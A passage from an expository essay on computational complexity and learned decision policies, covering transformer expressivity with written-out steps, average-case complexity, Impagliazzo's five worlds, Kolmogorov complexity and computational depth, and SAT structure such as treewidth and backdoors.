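| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need no more than logarithmic memory |
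| About *n* | Whatever a finite-state machine can decide, and nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| A fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal show that steps add power by building a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, at one token per machine step. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and slightly changes how the network rescales its internal numbers. It proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

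Li and colleagues trained models on large amounts of synthetic data for tasks that seem to need many operations in sequence, such as composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating a logical circuit. The models needed only a few layers to succeed when they wrote out intermediate steps. Otherwise, they needed a great many layers or failed. Li and colleagues also proved that polynomially many written steps are enough for every problem in P/poly if the weights may change with the input's length.

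Writing out steps raises a transformer's power from TC⁰ to P, or to P/poly if it has separate weights for each input length. If the premises above are true, neither is enough to solve SAT. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a 2026 result shows that softmax transformers can simulate any Turing machine when the number of steps is unlimited. Such a model could solve SAT by trying every assignment, but this would be explicit search and would take exponential time in the worst case.

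One limit on transformers doesn't depend on a conjecture. If numeric precision stays constant as inputs get longer, then at some lengths a single pass can't tell whether most of the input bits are ones, which a majority gate can do. If precision grows as log *n*, the limits again depend on conjectures, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P.

### Finite networks and lookup tables

A real network accepts inputs only up to some maximum length (Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of 256,000 tokens), so it has finitely many possible inputs. Strictly speaking, a theorem about what happens as *n* grows without limit implies nothing about such a network, because any finite problem can be solved in constant time if the constant may be as large as we like.

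Aaronson discusses this objection for chess. Perfect play on an *n* × *n* board provably takes exponential time, but on the ordinary 8 × 8 board it would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which is a constant and therefore formally polynomial. He replies that absurd constants could make any asymptotic claim irrelevant, but that this is rare. In his view such claims have "explanatory force until proven otherwise".

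A conjecture that specifies a rate of growth is more informative about finite cases. P ≠ NP could still be true if SAT had an algorithm that took *n*^(log *n*) steps, with the logarithm to base 2. At *n* = 50 that is about four billion steps, or four seconds on a computer that does a billion steps per second. The exponential time hypothesis, which one of the planning results in the previous section assumed, excludes such an algorithm. Its lower bound for *n* variables is 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some constant *c* above zero. The hypothesis doesn't specify the size of *c*, which greatly affects the number of steps.

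| Steps needed | Time for 50 variables | Time for 300 variables |
|---|---|---|
| n³, for comparison | 0.1 milliseconds | 27 milliseconds |
| 2^(n/10) | 32 nanoseconds | 1 second |
| 1.3ⁿ | 0.5 milliseconds | 5 × 10¹⁷ years |
| 2ⁿ | 13 days | 6 × 10⁷³ years |

If *c* were as small as one tenth, formulas with 300 variables would be easy, and they would become hard at around a thousand. To draw a conclusion about a particular network, we need to assume a specific rate, and it has to apply to circuits because the network may have had unlimited training. Suppose that every correct circuit for *n* variables has at least 1.3ⁿ gates. A network with a trillion parameters that processes 100,000 tokens does roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, at two operations per parameter per token. If each operation is worth a thousand gates, the total is 2 × 10²⁰ gates. That is far more than the minimum for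 50 variables, but it is less than the minimum for 300 by a factor of nearly 10¹⁴. Under this assumption, the network can't be right on all formulas with more than about 178 variables. A different rate would change that limit, but at this rate even a network a million times larger would gain only about 53 variables.

A lookup table that stored the right answer to every possible input would avoid all these limits on computation, since it would only have to find the right entry. Aaronson considers such a table for conversation. If a judge and a machine exchange at most 10²⁰ bits, a finite table can list the best reply to every possible history, but the table would be too large to fit in the observable universe. He concludes that anyone who claims a task is impossible for machines has to base the claim on the resources the task would require, because a finite task is always computable.

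For SAT, a lookup table becomes impossible at much smaller sizes than search does. With 50 variables, trying every assignment for one formula takes at most about two weeks, if checking an assignment counts as one step. But each of the 156,800 possible clauses is either in a formula or not, so there are 2¹⁵⁶⁸⁰⁰ formulas, a number with more than 47,000 digits. Aaronson cites an estimate that no observable process could involve more than about 10¹²² bits, so a network can't store an answer for each formula. It has to compute some of its answers from features that many formulas share.

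### How often the errors occur, and where

The three premises put almost no lower limit on the proportion of inputs that a policy gets wrong. Hemaspaandra and Williams describe a way to make an NP-complete problem look easy. Each SAT formula is padded so that a formula of length *m* becomes an input of length about m², and strings without the right padding count as "no". The new problem is still NP-complete because the padding is easy to add and remove. But a program that always answers "no" is wrong on at most about 2^√n of the 2ⁿ strings of length *n*. At n = 400, that is about a million errors among 2⁴⁰⁰ strings, so random testing would almost certainly never find one.

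At the opposite extreme, Nareddy and Mishra (2025), in *New Techniques for Constructing Rare-Case Hard Functions*, start from any NP-complete problem and build functions that small circuits almost always get wrong. If the third premise is true, then for each fixed exponent α there is such a function that no family of polynomial-size circuits can compute correctly on even one in nᵅ inputs. These functions are polynomials in modular arithmetic that count a problem's solutions, and they have many possible values, so a guess is rarely right. SAT may be much easier on typical inputs. Under the same assumption about NP, a fast policy may therefore fail almost never or almost always, depending on the problem and how its inputs are encoded.

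The argument doesn't identify the failing inputs either. A program can sometimes construct inputs on which a particular policy fails, but no single input defeats every policy, because a programmer can always store the right answer to that input. Two networks of the same size can make errors on entirely different inputs, so we need to know something about a network's training to find out where it fails.

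## Can a policy be right on almost every input it meets and still fail in the worst case?

A policy can be right on almost every input and still fail in the worst case, as the padded version of SAT shows. A program that always outputs "no" is almost never wrong on uniformly random strings. But people with formulas to solve will give it correctly padded formulas, and it will be wrong whenever the formula is satisfiable. Because the success rate depends on where the inputs come from, average-case complexity, which Leonid Levin founded in 1986, studies a problem together with a probability distribution over its inputs, a pair called a distributional problem.

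### Making errors and giving up

*Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) distinguishes two ways a fast algorithm can fall short. A heuristic algorithm always answers, but is wrong with some small probability δ over the choice of input. A learned policy that has to answer every input is a heuristic algorithm. An errorless algorithm is never wrong, but outputs "don't know" with probability δ. Replacing each "don't know" with a coin toss turns an errorless algorithm into a heuristic one with half the failure rate. Turning a heuristic algorithm into an errorless one is harder, because nothing marks which of its answers are wrong. In SAT, a satisfying assignment proves that a "yes" is right, but a "no" comes with no similar proof.

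Errorless algorithms are closely related to algorithms that are always right but sometimes slow, since a user can stop a slow run and record "don't know". To say when such an algorithm is fast on average, we might take the mean of its running times, but the mean is too fragile. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every input of length *n* except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. Its mean time on uniformly random inputs is about n². On a different kind of computer that squares every running time, the exceptional input takes 2²ⁿ steps, and the mean rises to about 2ⁿ. Levin's definition avoids this problem by requiring that longer running times be correspondingly rarer. For some polynomial *p* and some ε > 0, every time limit T must satisfy

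P(running time ≥ T) ≤ p(n) / T^ε.

Squaring all the running times only halves ε. Under the definition, stopping after (p(n)/δ)^(1/ε) steps leaves at most a fraction δ of inputs unanswered, so fewer refusals require more steps. If p(n) = n and ε = 1/2, then at length 100 a refusal rate of 1% takes 10⁸ steps, and a rate of 0.01% takes 10¹².

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Hard inputs might exist even if no one can produce them. The theory makes this precise with samplable distributions, from which a polynomial-time randomised program can draw inputs. Bogdanov and Trevisan mention an argument that every distribution found in nature should be samplable.

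In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that are consistent with what complexity theorists can prove. Brzuska and Couteau summarise them in *On Building Fine-Grained One-Way Functions from Strong Average-Case Hardness*. Three of the worlds differ over one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Multiplying two large random primes is a standard candidate, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product.

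| World | What holds there | Hard inputs to NP problems |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP | There are none |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but every NP problem is easy on average for every samplable distribution | They exist, but no fast process produces them often |
| Pessiland | Some NP problem is hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | A fast process can produce them, but not along with their solutions |
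| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | A fast process can produce them along with their solutions |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | As in Minicrypt, and strangers can also use them to communicate secretly |

The worst case matters least in the world called Heuristica. No fast algorithm there would be right on every input, but for any samplable source of inputs, some fast algorithm would be right almost always. That algorithm may depend on the source, however, so someone examining a particular policy might still build a source that favors inputs the policy gets wrong.

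In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, by contrast, a short program can generate inputs on which every fast algorithm fails nearly every time. If the one-way function also resists polynomial-size circuits, which can have any weights, no amount of training helps. Nobody has proved which world we live in. Bogdanov and Trevisan believe one-way functions exist, which would rule out the first three worlds.

### Every samplable source reduces to random bits

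Results about uniformly random inputs are relevant to a policy even though the inputs it meets are rarely uniformly random. Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990 that, for NP as a whole, uniformly random inputs are as hard as those from any samplable distribution. If every NP problem has a fast randomised algorithm that succeeds on most uniformly random inputs, then every NP problem also has one that succeeds on most inputs from any given samplable distribution.

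Suppose a sampler *S* turns random bits *r* into an input *x* = *S*(*r*). Deciding whether the answer for *S*(*r*) is yes is an NP problem whose input, *r*, is uniformly random, so by assumption it is easy on average. To use this on a given *x*, we need to invert *S* to find random bits that would have produced *x*. This would be infeasible if *S* were a one-way function, but inverting a function is also an NP search problem, so one-way functions don't exist if NP is easy on uniformly random inputs. A fast program can therefore recover suitable bits for most *x* and use them to answer the question about *x*.

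Whether all of NP is easy on average depends on a single problem, bounded halting. Its input consists of a program that may make guesses, an input for that program and a time limit. The question is whether some sequence of guesses makes the program accept in time. A fast randomised algorithm that does well on average on random inputs to this problem would rule out Pessiland, Minicrypt and Cryptomania.

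The theory is much less informative about particular problems. If any NP problem is hard on average for some samplable distribution, then every NP-hard problem is hard on average for some samplable distribution, including the problem of choosing as the ideal rule would. But the distribution in the proof consists of translated instances of some other problem, and Bogdanov and Trevisan call it very unnatural. Even for SAT formulas with randomly chosen clauses, no theorem of this kind confirms researchers' belief that they are hard at certain ratios of clauses to variables.

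### The first error has a short description

Under the universal distribution, a policy can make errors very rare only if the problem is also easy in the worst case. This distribution gives each string *x* the weight 2^(−K(*x*)), where K(*x*), the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x*. A program that prints a million zeros needs little more than the number one million, which takes 20 bits. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than a million bits. Up to a constant factor, the weight of *x* is the probability that a computer prints *x* when its program is chosen by coin tosses.

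Levin, and later Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, proved that average-case and worst-case tractability coincide under this distribution. Bogdanov and Trevisan's version assumes that a single polynomial-time policy handles inputs of every length and that some slower method always gives the right answer. If the policy's errors have a total probability of at most 1/n³ among inputs of length *n*, for every *n*, then the policy errs on only finitely many inputs. Stored answers can correct those errors, so the problem is in P.

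To prove this, suppose that the policy errs on some input of length *n*. A program can find the first such input in alphabetical order by going through all 2ⁿ strings, running both the policy and the slower method on each, and stopping at the first disagreement. The search may take longer than the age of the universe, but K(x) takes no account of running time. The program consists of a fixed part of *c* bits, which contains the policy, the slower method and the search, and about log n + 2 log log n bits that specify *n*. The first error therefore has a weight of at least about

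2⁻ᶜ / (n (log n)²).

Restricting to strings of length *n* can only raise this probability. For large enough *n* it exceeds 1/n³, which contradicts the assumption about the policy's errors. So the policy makes no errors on inputs beyond some length.

The required *n* depends heavily on *c*. With *c* = 0, the first error at length 1,000 would have a probability of about one in 100,000, far above the permitted one in a billion. With *c* = 100, which is about thirteen characters of text, the contradiction appears only at lengths above 6 × 10¹⁶. A trained network has billions or trillions of weights, so the theorem gives no useful bound for it at practical input lengths.

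The proof also requires *c* to stay the same as *n* grows. If developers train a new network for each input length, the description of the first error has to include the new weights or a way to reproduce them, such as the training program, its random seed and a compressed copy of its data. These can be far shorter than the weights if the policy learned a game by playing against itself.

Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, prove that under this distribution, the average running time of any algorithm that always halts is within a constant factor of its worst-case time. The distribution gives more weight to inputs with short descriptions, and the first of the slowest inputs at each length has a short description. Their example is Quicksort, a sorting method that takes about n log n steps on a randomly ordered list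 but about n² on one that is already sorted. For a million items, that is about twenty million steps compared with a trillion. Sorted lists have short descriptions, so Quicksort's average under the universal distribution is of the order of n². Similarly, every algorithm for an NP-complete problem takes more than polynomial time on average under this distribution unless P = NP.

Li and Vitanyi conclude that worst-case complexity matters in practice. They argue that real inputs come from computable processes, and that a typical input from a simple computable process has about the same probability under the universal distribution as under the process itself. Quicksort gives some support for this, since programmers often sort lists that are nearly in order. But two distributions can agree on typical inputs and still give different average running times. Random ordering is also a simple computable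 process, and Quicksort is fast on the lists it produces. The average under the universal distribution is high because of a few inputs that random ordering almost never produces.

### An ideal agent with a universal prior

Ray Solomonoff introduced the universal distribution in 1964 as a prior for predicting sequences when nothing is known about their source. An ideal agent with this prior can use the theorem to assess a fast policy that might make its decisions. If the decision problem is not in P, the agent must expect the policy to err with probability above 1/n³ at infinitely many input lengths n. For the agent, this error probability is not negligible in the complexity-theoretic sense, which requires it to eventually fall below every inverse polynomial.

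The inputs on which a policy fails may still be rare. The theorem permits a policy that errs on only one input in a million, at any input length above 100. Whether the agent should accept such a policy depends on how bad each error is. The agent's assessment also changes as it learns about its inputs. After seeing thousands of randomly ordered lists, it will expect more of them and give sorted lists much less weight.

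No program can follow this agent's rule, because K(x) is not computable. No program with a guaranteed time limit can draw inputs from the universal distribution either. Heuristica is therefore compatible with the theorem, because problems in Heuristica need to be easy only on samplable distributions.

### Computational depth

The program in the proof found the first error by exhaustive search. A process with limited time can't do this, so we should measure an input's description length using only programs that print it quickly. Let Kᵖ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within p(n) steps, for a polynomial *p*. The difference Kᵖ(x) − K(x) is the computational depth of *x*. *Computational Depth* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) describes depth as a measure of the "nonrandom" or "useful" information in a string.

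| Input of length *n* | Shortest program | Shortest fast program | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About log *n* bits | About log *n* bits | Near 0 |
| Coin tosses | About *n* bits | About *n* bits | Near 0 |
| Product of two random primes | About *n* bits | About *n* bits | Near 0 |
| First error of a fixed policy | About log *n* bits plus a constant | Up to about *n* bits, if only a long search finds it | Up to about *n* |

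Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, use depth to characterise the problems that are easy on average for every samplable distribution. These are exactly the problems for which, whatever polynomial *p* we choose, some algorithm always gives the right answer and takes at most

2^(O(Kᵖ(x) − K(x) + log n))

steps on each input *x*, where O(...) allows a constant multiple. On inputs with depth near zero this is polynomial time, and it can grow exponentially with depth.

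Deep inputs are rare in the output of any fast process. A polynomial-time sampler produces *x* with probability at most 2^(−Kᵖ(x)), up to a polynomial factor. If *x* has depth *d* or more, 2^(−Kᵖ(x)) is at most 2⁻ᵈ times the universal weight of *x*. The universal weights of all strings add up to at most 1, so the total probability that the sampler produces an input of depth *d* or more is at most about 2⁻ᵈ. An algorithm can therefore take exponentially longer on deeper inputs and still satisfy Levin's definition.

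The same reasoning works in reverse. A fast program can pick another program at random, run it for p(n) steps and output the result, which produces every *x* with probability at least about 2^(−Kᵖ(x)). Suppose that an algorithm is fast on average for this source but takes T steps on each of 2ʳ inputs that share the same value of Kᵖ. Each of these inputs can be described by its position in a list, which takes about *r* bits, so K(x) is at most about *r*. Together the inputs have a probability of about 2^(r − Kᵖ(x)), which is at least about 2^(−depth). For inputs this common, Levin's definition limits T to an exponential in the depth.

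The step of Antunes and Fortnow's proof that limits what a sampler can produce relies on an unproved assumption. It assumes that some problem solvable in time 2^(O(n)) requires exponentially large circuits, even if the circuits have gates that solve problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, report a later version that avoids this assumption by replacing Kᵖ with a measure in which the fast program can read a random string.

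By the theorem, if a problem is easy on average for all samplable distributions, some polynomial-time policy fails only on inputs whose depth exceeds a constant multiple of log *n*, and it will rarely receive one. Such inputs typically contain the result of a long computation. But the theorem is about the best algorithm for a problem, and training may produce a worse one that also fails on shallow inputs.

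Depth does not provide this protection when a problem is hard on average. The product of two random primes has almost no depth, and a computer can generate one quickly, but no known algorithm can factor it quickly when the primes are large. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, a factoring policy will fail on ordinary random inputs.

### Does worst-case hardness imply average-case hardness?

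Complexity theorists want to rule out Heuristica by proving that if P ≠ NP, some NP problem is hard on average for a samplable distribution. They usually try to do this with a worst-case to average-case reduction, which uses an algorithm that works on most inputs to solve the problem on every input.

Some problems have a simple reduction of this kind. Suppose a program computes a quadratic polynomial *f* in arithmetic modulo a large prime and is wrong on 1% of inputs. To find f(x) for a particular *x*, pick a random number *r* and use the identity

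f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r).

Each of the three points on the right is uniformly random, so the chance that the program is wrong on at least one of them is at most 3%, even if it fails on *x* itself. Repeating this with new values of *r* and taking the majority answer makes the chance of an error as small as we like.

Reductions that extend this idea show that worst-case and average-case hardness are equivalent for PSPACE and EXP. If fast randomised programs can't solve every problem in PSPACE, they also can't solve every problem in it on average. Planning with a hidden state is PSPACE-hard, so under the same assumption some samplable distribution of planning problems is hard on average, and planning has no counterpart to Heuristica.

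For NP the method probably fails. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow showed in 1993 that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if an NP-complete problem had a reduction that uses only random queries of this kind, all fixed in advance. Bogdanov and Trevisan later extended the result to queries with any distribution, as long as they are all fixed in advance. A reduction might still work if each query can depend on earlier answers, or if the reduction can use the algorithm's code. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai found a worst-case to average-case reduction for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, but those problems are not known to be NP-complete.

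Shuichi Hirahara made progress in 2021 with an argument based on depth, the difference in length between an input's shortest descriptions under two time limits. In a version for randomised algorithms that Lu and Oliveira describe, if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average for samplable distributions, then each has an algorithm that takes at most 2^(O(n/log n)) steps on every input. As the time limit rises, the shortest description can shrink by about *n* bits in total. If each limit is a fixed power of the previous one, about log *n* limits fit below 2^(n/log n). Between some neighbouring pair, the description therefore shrinks by at most about n/log n bits, and at that time scale the input is shallow enough to solve.

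If any problem in the polynomial hierarchy takes much more than 2^(n/log n) steps in the worst case, then some problem in it is hard on average. The result for NP itself is weaker, and no one has ruled out that NP is easy on average but exponentially hard in the worst case. Chen, Hirahara and Vafa extended the approach to nearly linear running times. They proved that, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, some problem whose solutions can be checked in linear time has no nearly linear average-case algorithm whose running time on a given input can be estimated equally quickly.

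### Hard instances from scrambled circuits

Assumptions from cryptography give a stronger link. Ilango and Lombardi (2025), in *Cryptography meets worst-case complexity*, study circuit-SAT, the task of finding an input that makes a given circuit output 1. They assume that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is a way of scrambling circuits so that, if two circuits of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which of them a scrambled version came from. The scrambling must be secure even against attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time.

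Their reduction starts with any circuit *C* that has a satisfying input and proceeds as follows.

1. A standard method due to Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani reduces the problem to circuits that have exactly one satisfying input.
2. A random string *z* moves that input to a random place. The new circuit flips the bits of its input wherever *z* has a 1 and then runs *C*. If only 0110 satisfies *C* and *z* is 1011, then only 1101 satisfies the new circuit.
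3. Obfuscation scrambles the new circuit. Nobody can then feasibly distinguish it from a scrambled circuit that simply checks whether its input equals a randomly chosen string.

An algorithm that often solves scrambled versions of the simple checking circuits must therefore solve the scrambled version of *C* about as often. Flipping the same bits back turns its answer into a solution for *C*. If the algorithm takes an hour and succeeds on 1% of random instances, about a hundred attempts, each with a new *z*, should solve any circuit that has exactly one solution.

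The reduction is *fine-grained*, meaning it preserves the amount of hardness almost exactly. If the worst case of circuit-SAT takes nearly as long as trying all 2ⁿ inputs, then so does solving the random scrambled circuits. A fast policy would fail on almost all of these circuits, although whoever generates one knows the answer, having chosen the string it checks for. An earlier result from 2014 also derived average-case hardness from obfuscation and worst-case hardness, but the problems it produced could be no harder than breaking the obfuscation.

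This doesn't rule out Heuristica. All known constructions of obfuscation rest on assumptions that imply some NP problems are hard on average, so anyone who accepts those assumptions has already rejected Heuristica. Ilango and Lombardi go further by showing that, under these assumptions, a fast program can generate circuits that are almost as hard as the hardest circuits.

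## Which regularities make an intractable decision problem easy?

Scrambling a circuit hides every regularity that a solver could use, but formulas from engineering usually still have such regularities. Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003), in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity*, reported that SAT programs could handle up to a million variables and five million clauses when the formulas came from planning or from model checking, which looks for faults in a design. Theorists can explain part of this success, because they have proved that certain kinds of structure make an otherwise intractable problem quick to solve.

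### Treewidth

Bayesian inference is easy when the variables form a chain. In Gershman and Goodman's chain of command, an officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior has defected and 0.3 if not. Suppose the general has defected, and we want the probability that the fiftieth officer below him will too. Adding up every combination of choices by the 49 officers in between takes 2⁴⁹ terms, about 560 trillion. But we can work down the chain one officer at a time. The first officer defects with probability 0.7, the second with 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and the third with 0.7 × 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.42 = 0.532. Each officer requires two multiplications, so the whole calculation takes about a hundred. This method works because an officer's choice depends on the people above him only through his immediate superior.

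Now suppose that the fifty officers decide independently, but a spy has filed a report on every pair, and the chance of each report depends on what both officers did. There are 1,225 reports, and 4,950 numbers describe the whole network. To find the probability that one officer has defected, we again have to sum over the choices of the others. But the first officer we remove shares a report with each of the other 49, so summing over his choices produces a table with 2⁴⁹ entries.

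Treewidth measures this difference. To find it, we draw a line between any two variables that appear in the same probability table. We then remove the variables one at a time, each time joining all the remaining neighbours of the removed variable to each other. The treewidth is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when we remove it, using the removal order that makes this number smallest. It is 1 for the chain and 49 for the officers with the spy. With *n* yes-or-no variables and treewidth *w*, inference takes roughly n × 2^(w+1) steps. Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that exact inference is tractable if both the treewidth and the number of values per variable have a fixed limit.

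Treewidth does the same for SAT when measured on the graph that links each variable to the clauses it appears in. *Strong Backdoors to Bounded Treewidth SAT* (2012) notes that for any fixed treewidth, deciding whether a formula is satisfiable and counting its solutions both take linear time. The bet that decides SAT is therefore easy for an agent whose formulas all have low treewidth.

### Random formulas and the peak near 4.27

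Each clause of a random 3-SAT formula contains three variables chosen at random, each negated with probability one half. Any given assignment satisfies such a clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses has 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ satisfying assignments on average.

| Clauses per variable | Average number of solutions, 100 variables | Typical formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | Satisfiable, with a great many solutions |
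| 4.27 | 200,000 | May have solutions or none |
| 6 | 0.00002 | Unsatisfiable |

The average in the middle row is misleading, because a minority of formulas with very many solutions pulls it up while many others have none. As the number of clauses per variable increases, the share of satisfiable formulas drops from nearly all to nearly none, and the drop is sharper for larger *n*. Experiments and calculations from statistical physics put the drop at about 4.27 clauses per variable.

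Solving times peak at about the same ratio. With few clauses, a search soon finds one of the many solutions. With many clauses, a wrong choice leads to a contradiction after the search has set only a few more variables, so it can abandon that branch early. Near 4.27, solutions are scarce and contradictions appear late. Solving times fall only gradually beyond the peak. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that at any fixed ratio above the peak, the usual kind of proof that a random formula is unsatisfiable almost always has exponential length.

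A learned policy could do well on most random formulas by dividing the number of clauses by the number of variables, without using the contents of the clauses. It should answer "satisfiable" at a ratio of 3 and "unsatisfiable" at a ratio of 6. This shortcut is little better than random guessing at the peak of difficulty, which lies between these ratios. Formulas from the peak are therefore a more demanding test, and researchers have tried them on language models.

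### Backdoors

Some formulas have high treewidth but become simple once a few variables have values. Williams and colleagues called these variables a backdoor. They defined it using a *sub-solver*, a polynomial-time program that either solves a formula or rejects it as too difficult. A set of variables is a backdoor if, for some assignment to them, the sub-solver finds a solution to the remaining formula. It is a strong backdoor if, for every assignment, the sub-solver either finds a solution or proves that none exists.

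In the formula (p or q or r) and (not p or q or not r) and (p or not q or not r), the variable r alone is a strong backdoor. Setting r to false leaves "p or q", and setting it to true leaves "not p or q" and "p or not q". Either way, each remaining clause has only two parts, and a simple program can solve such formulas in linear time.

Williams and colleagues modified a solver called Satz-rand to measure backdoors in practical formulas. The modified solver recorded the smallest number of variables it had set before its simplification step found a solution.

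| Formula | Variables | Clauses | Backdoor | Assignments to the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistics.d (a planning problem) | 6,783 | 437,431 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 3bitadd32 | 8,704 | 32,316 | 53 | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| pipe 01 | 7,736 | 26,087 | 23 | 8 million |
| qg 30 1 | 1,235 | 8,523 | 14 | 16,384 |
| qg 35 1 | 1,597 | 10,658 | 15 | 32,768 |

A solver that knew the twelve backdoor variables in the logistics problem would have to try at most 4,096 assignments to them. Finding those variables is hard because there are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783. Real solvers use rules of thumb to pick the next variable, and they restart often. If a rule picks a new backdoor variable half of the time, about one run in 4,096 starts with all twelve. If each run also tries every assignment to its first twelve variables, the solver needs about 17 million trials on average. Williams and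 colleagues prove that with a good enough rule, solving takes polynomial time when the backdoor has at most about log *n* variables. They think this is the closest of their models to how effective solvers behave.

Every backdoor in the table contains less than 2% of its formula's variables, but *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) shows that a small share does not make a formula easy. If we add m² − m new variables to any formula with *m* variables, and give each new variable a clause that forces it to be true, the original variables are a strong backdoor and are easy to find, but the formula is exactly as hard as before. With *m* = 300, the backdoor is 0.3% of the 90,000 variables. The number of assignments to the backdoor variables is a better measure, and for the formula with 53 backdoor variables that number is too large for the backdoor alone to explain why a solver succeeds.

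Backdoors are also hard to find in theory. According to *Backdoors to Tractable Answer-Set Programming* (2011), deciding whether a formula has a strong backdoor of a given size is NP-hard for most useful sub-solvers. The search can still be practical if the size *k* is small. Bilyk, Munduzbaev and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT*, give an algorithm for backdoors that reduce a formula's graph to treewidth 1. Its running time is proportional to the formula's length, multiplied by a factor that grows like 2^(2ᵏ). For treewidth 2 or more, they show that no algorithm can confine the exponential growth in running time to *k* unless a standard conjecture is false. An older method by Serge Gaspers and Stefan Szeider avoids this limit by accepting a larger backdoor, with up to 2ᵏ variables when *k* would be enough. If the smallest backdoor has five variables, the method may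 return one with 32, which raises the number of assignments to try from 32 to about four billion.

### Smoothed analysis

Noise in the input can also protect a solver from its worst case. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis, which takes the worst possible input, adds a small random error to each number in it, and measures the average running time over those errors. Their main example was the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programming (maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints). The method takes exponential time on some specially built inputs, but its smoothed running time is polynomial in the input size and in 1/σ, where σ is the typical size of the errors. The slow inputs are so isolated that an input with ordinary measurement error would almost never be one of them. Williams and colleagues doubt that this carries over to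 discrete problems. A logical formula has no equivalent of a small numerical error, since deleting a single "not" can change the answer.

### Planning with informative observations

The simplest hard planning problems involve worlds in which the agent observes nothing. Golowich and colleagues exclude such worlds by requiring *observability*: if two beliefs about the state are far apart, they must predict noticeably different observations. Let b and b′ be any two probability distributions over states, and let P_b(y) be the probability of observation *y* if the state is drawn from b. The world is γ-observable if

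Σ |P_b(y) − P_b′(y)| ≥ γ Σ |b(s) − b′(s)|,

where the left-hand sum is over observations and the right-hand one over states. A sensor that reports the true state half the time, and otherwise a random one, has γ = 1/2. The random reports are the same under both beliefs, and the true ones preserve half of the difference. The condition doesn't restrict how the state changes or how actions affect it.

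The walker's barometer fails this test. It falls with probability 0.1 in dry weather, 0.5 in drizzle and 0.9 in a downpour. A walker who is certain of drizzle expects it to fall with probability 0.5, and so does one who thinks dry weather and a downpour equally likely. The two beliefs are as far apart as possible but give each observation the same probability, so γ = 0. Observability always fails when there are fewer possible observations than states.

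Dobson and colleagues use a weaker condition, *decodability*. A world is ρ-decodable if some rule, possibly randomized, guesses the state correctly from the current observation alone with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. For the barometer, the best rule guesses drizzle with probability 9/19 regardless of the reading, and otherwise guesses a downpour if the barometer fell and dry weather if it didn't. This rule is right with probability 9/19, or about 0.47, in each kind of weather, compared with 0.33 for a blind guess.

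A planner in a decodable world can rely mainly on recent steps. The chance that the guesses are wrong *L* times in a row is at most (1 − ρ)ᴸ, which is less than e^(−ρL). This is no more than δ if

L = ln(1/δ) / ρ.

For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives 6.9/0.5, or about 14 steps. The exact calculation gives 10 steps, since 0.5¹⁰ is just under 0.001. If the planner knew which guess was the last correct one, it could start from the guessed state, apply the actions and observations since then, and ignore everything earlier.

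The planner doesn't know how many steps ago the last correct guess was. For each possible number of steps *q*, from 0 to *L* − 1, it therefore computes what it should believe about the current state, using only the most recent *L* steps. It also keeps *L* weights, which record how probable each value of *q* is, and updates them after every observation. Older history affects its belief only through these weights. Rounding the weights to a grid leaves a finite number of possible situations, and dynamic programming can find a good action for each.

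The full proof needs a longer window because it assumes only a ρ/2 probability of a correct guess at each step, and long runs of failures must be rare over the whole task. For a task with *H* steps, rewards of at most 1 per step and a permitted total loss of ε, the window is (2/ρ) ln(4H²/ε). With ρ = 0.5, *H* = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 52 steps.

Golowich and colleagues' algorithm discards the older history. They prove that in an observable world with *S* states, the effect of a wrong starting belief fades. After *t* steps, the average distance between the correct belief and one computed from a uniform starting point is at most S(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ. With 100 states and γ = 1/2, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 107 steps. Decodability doesn't guarantee such rapid fading. Dobson and colleagues describe a world in which the state always stays in one of two groups, and each observation gives at best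 weak evidence of which one. The number of steps needed to forget a wrong starting belief then grows in proportion to *S*. Their planner still works because its weights accumulate this evidence.

With *A* actions and *O* possible observations, the planner's running time is a polynomial multiplied by

(C₁ A O S H / ε)^(C₂ log(C₃ H/ε) / ρ),

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. If *A*, *O*, *S* and *H* are all at most *K*, and ρ and ε are fixed, this is *K* raised to a multiple of log *K*. Such a running time is called quasipolynomial. For *K* = 1,000 and a multiple of 1, it is about 10³⁰ steps, whereas 2ᴷ is about 10³⁰¹. The result describes how the cost grows, and nobody would run the algorithm as it stands. Even with two actions, two observations and two states, a 52-step window allows up to 8⁵², or about 10⁴⁷, recent histories.

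### A lower bound that may have lost its premise

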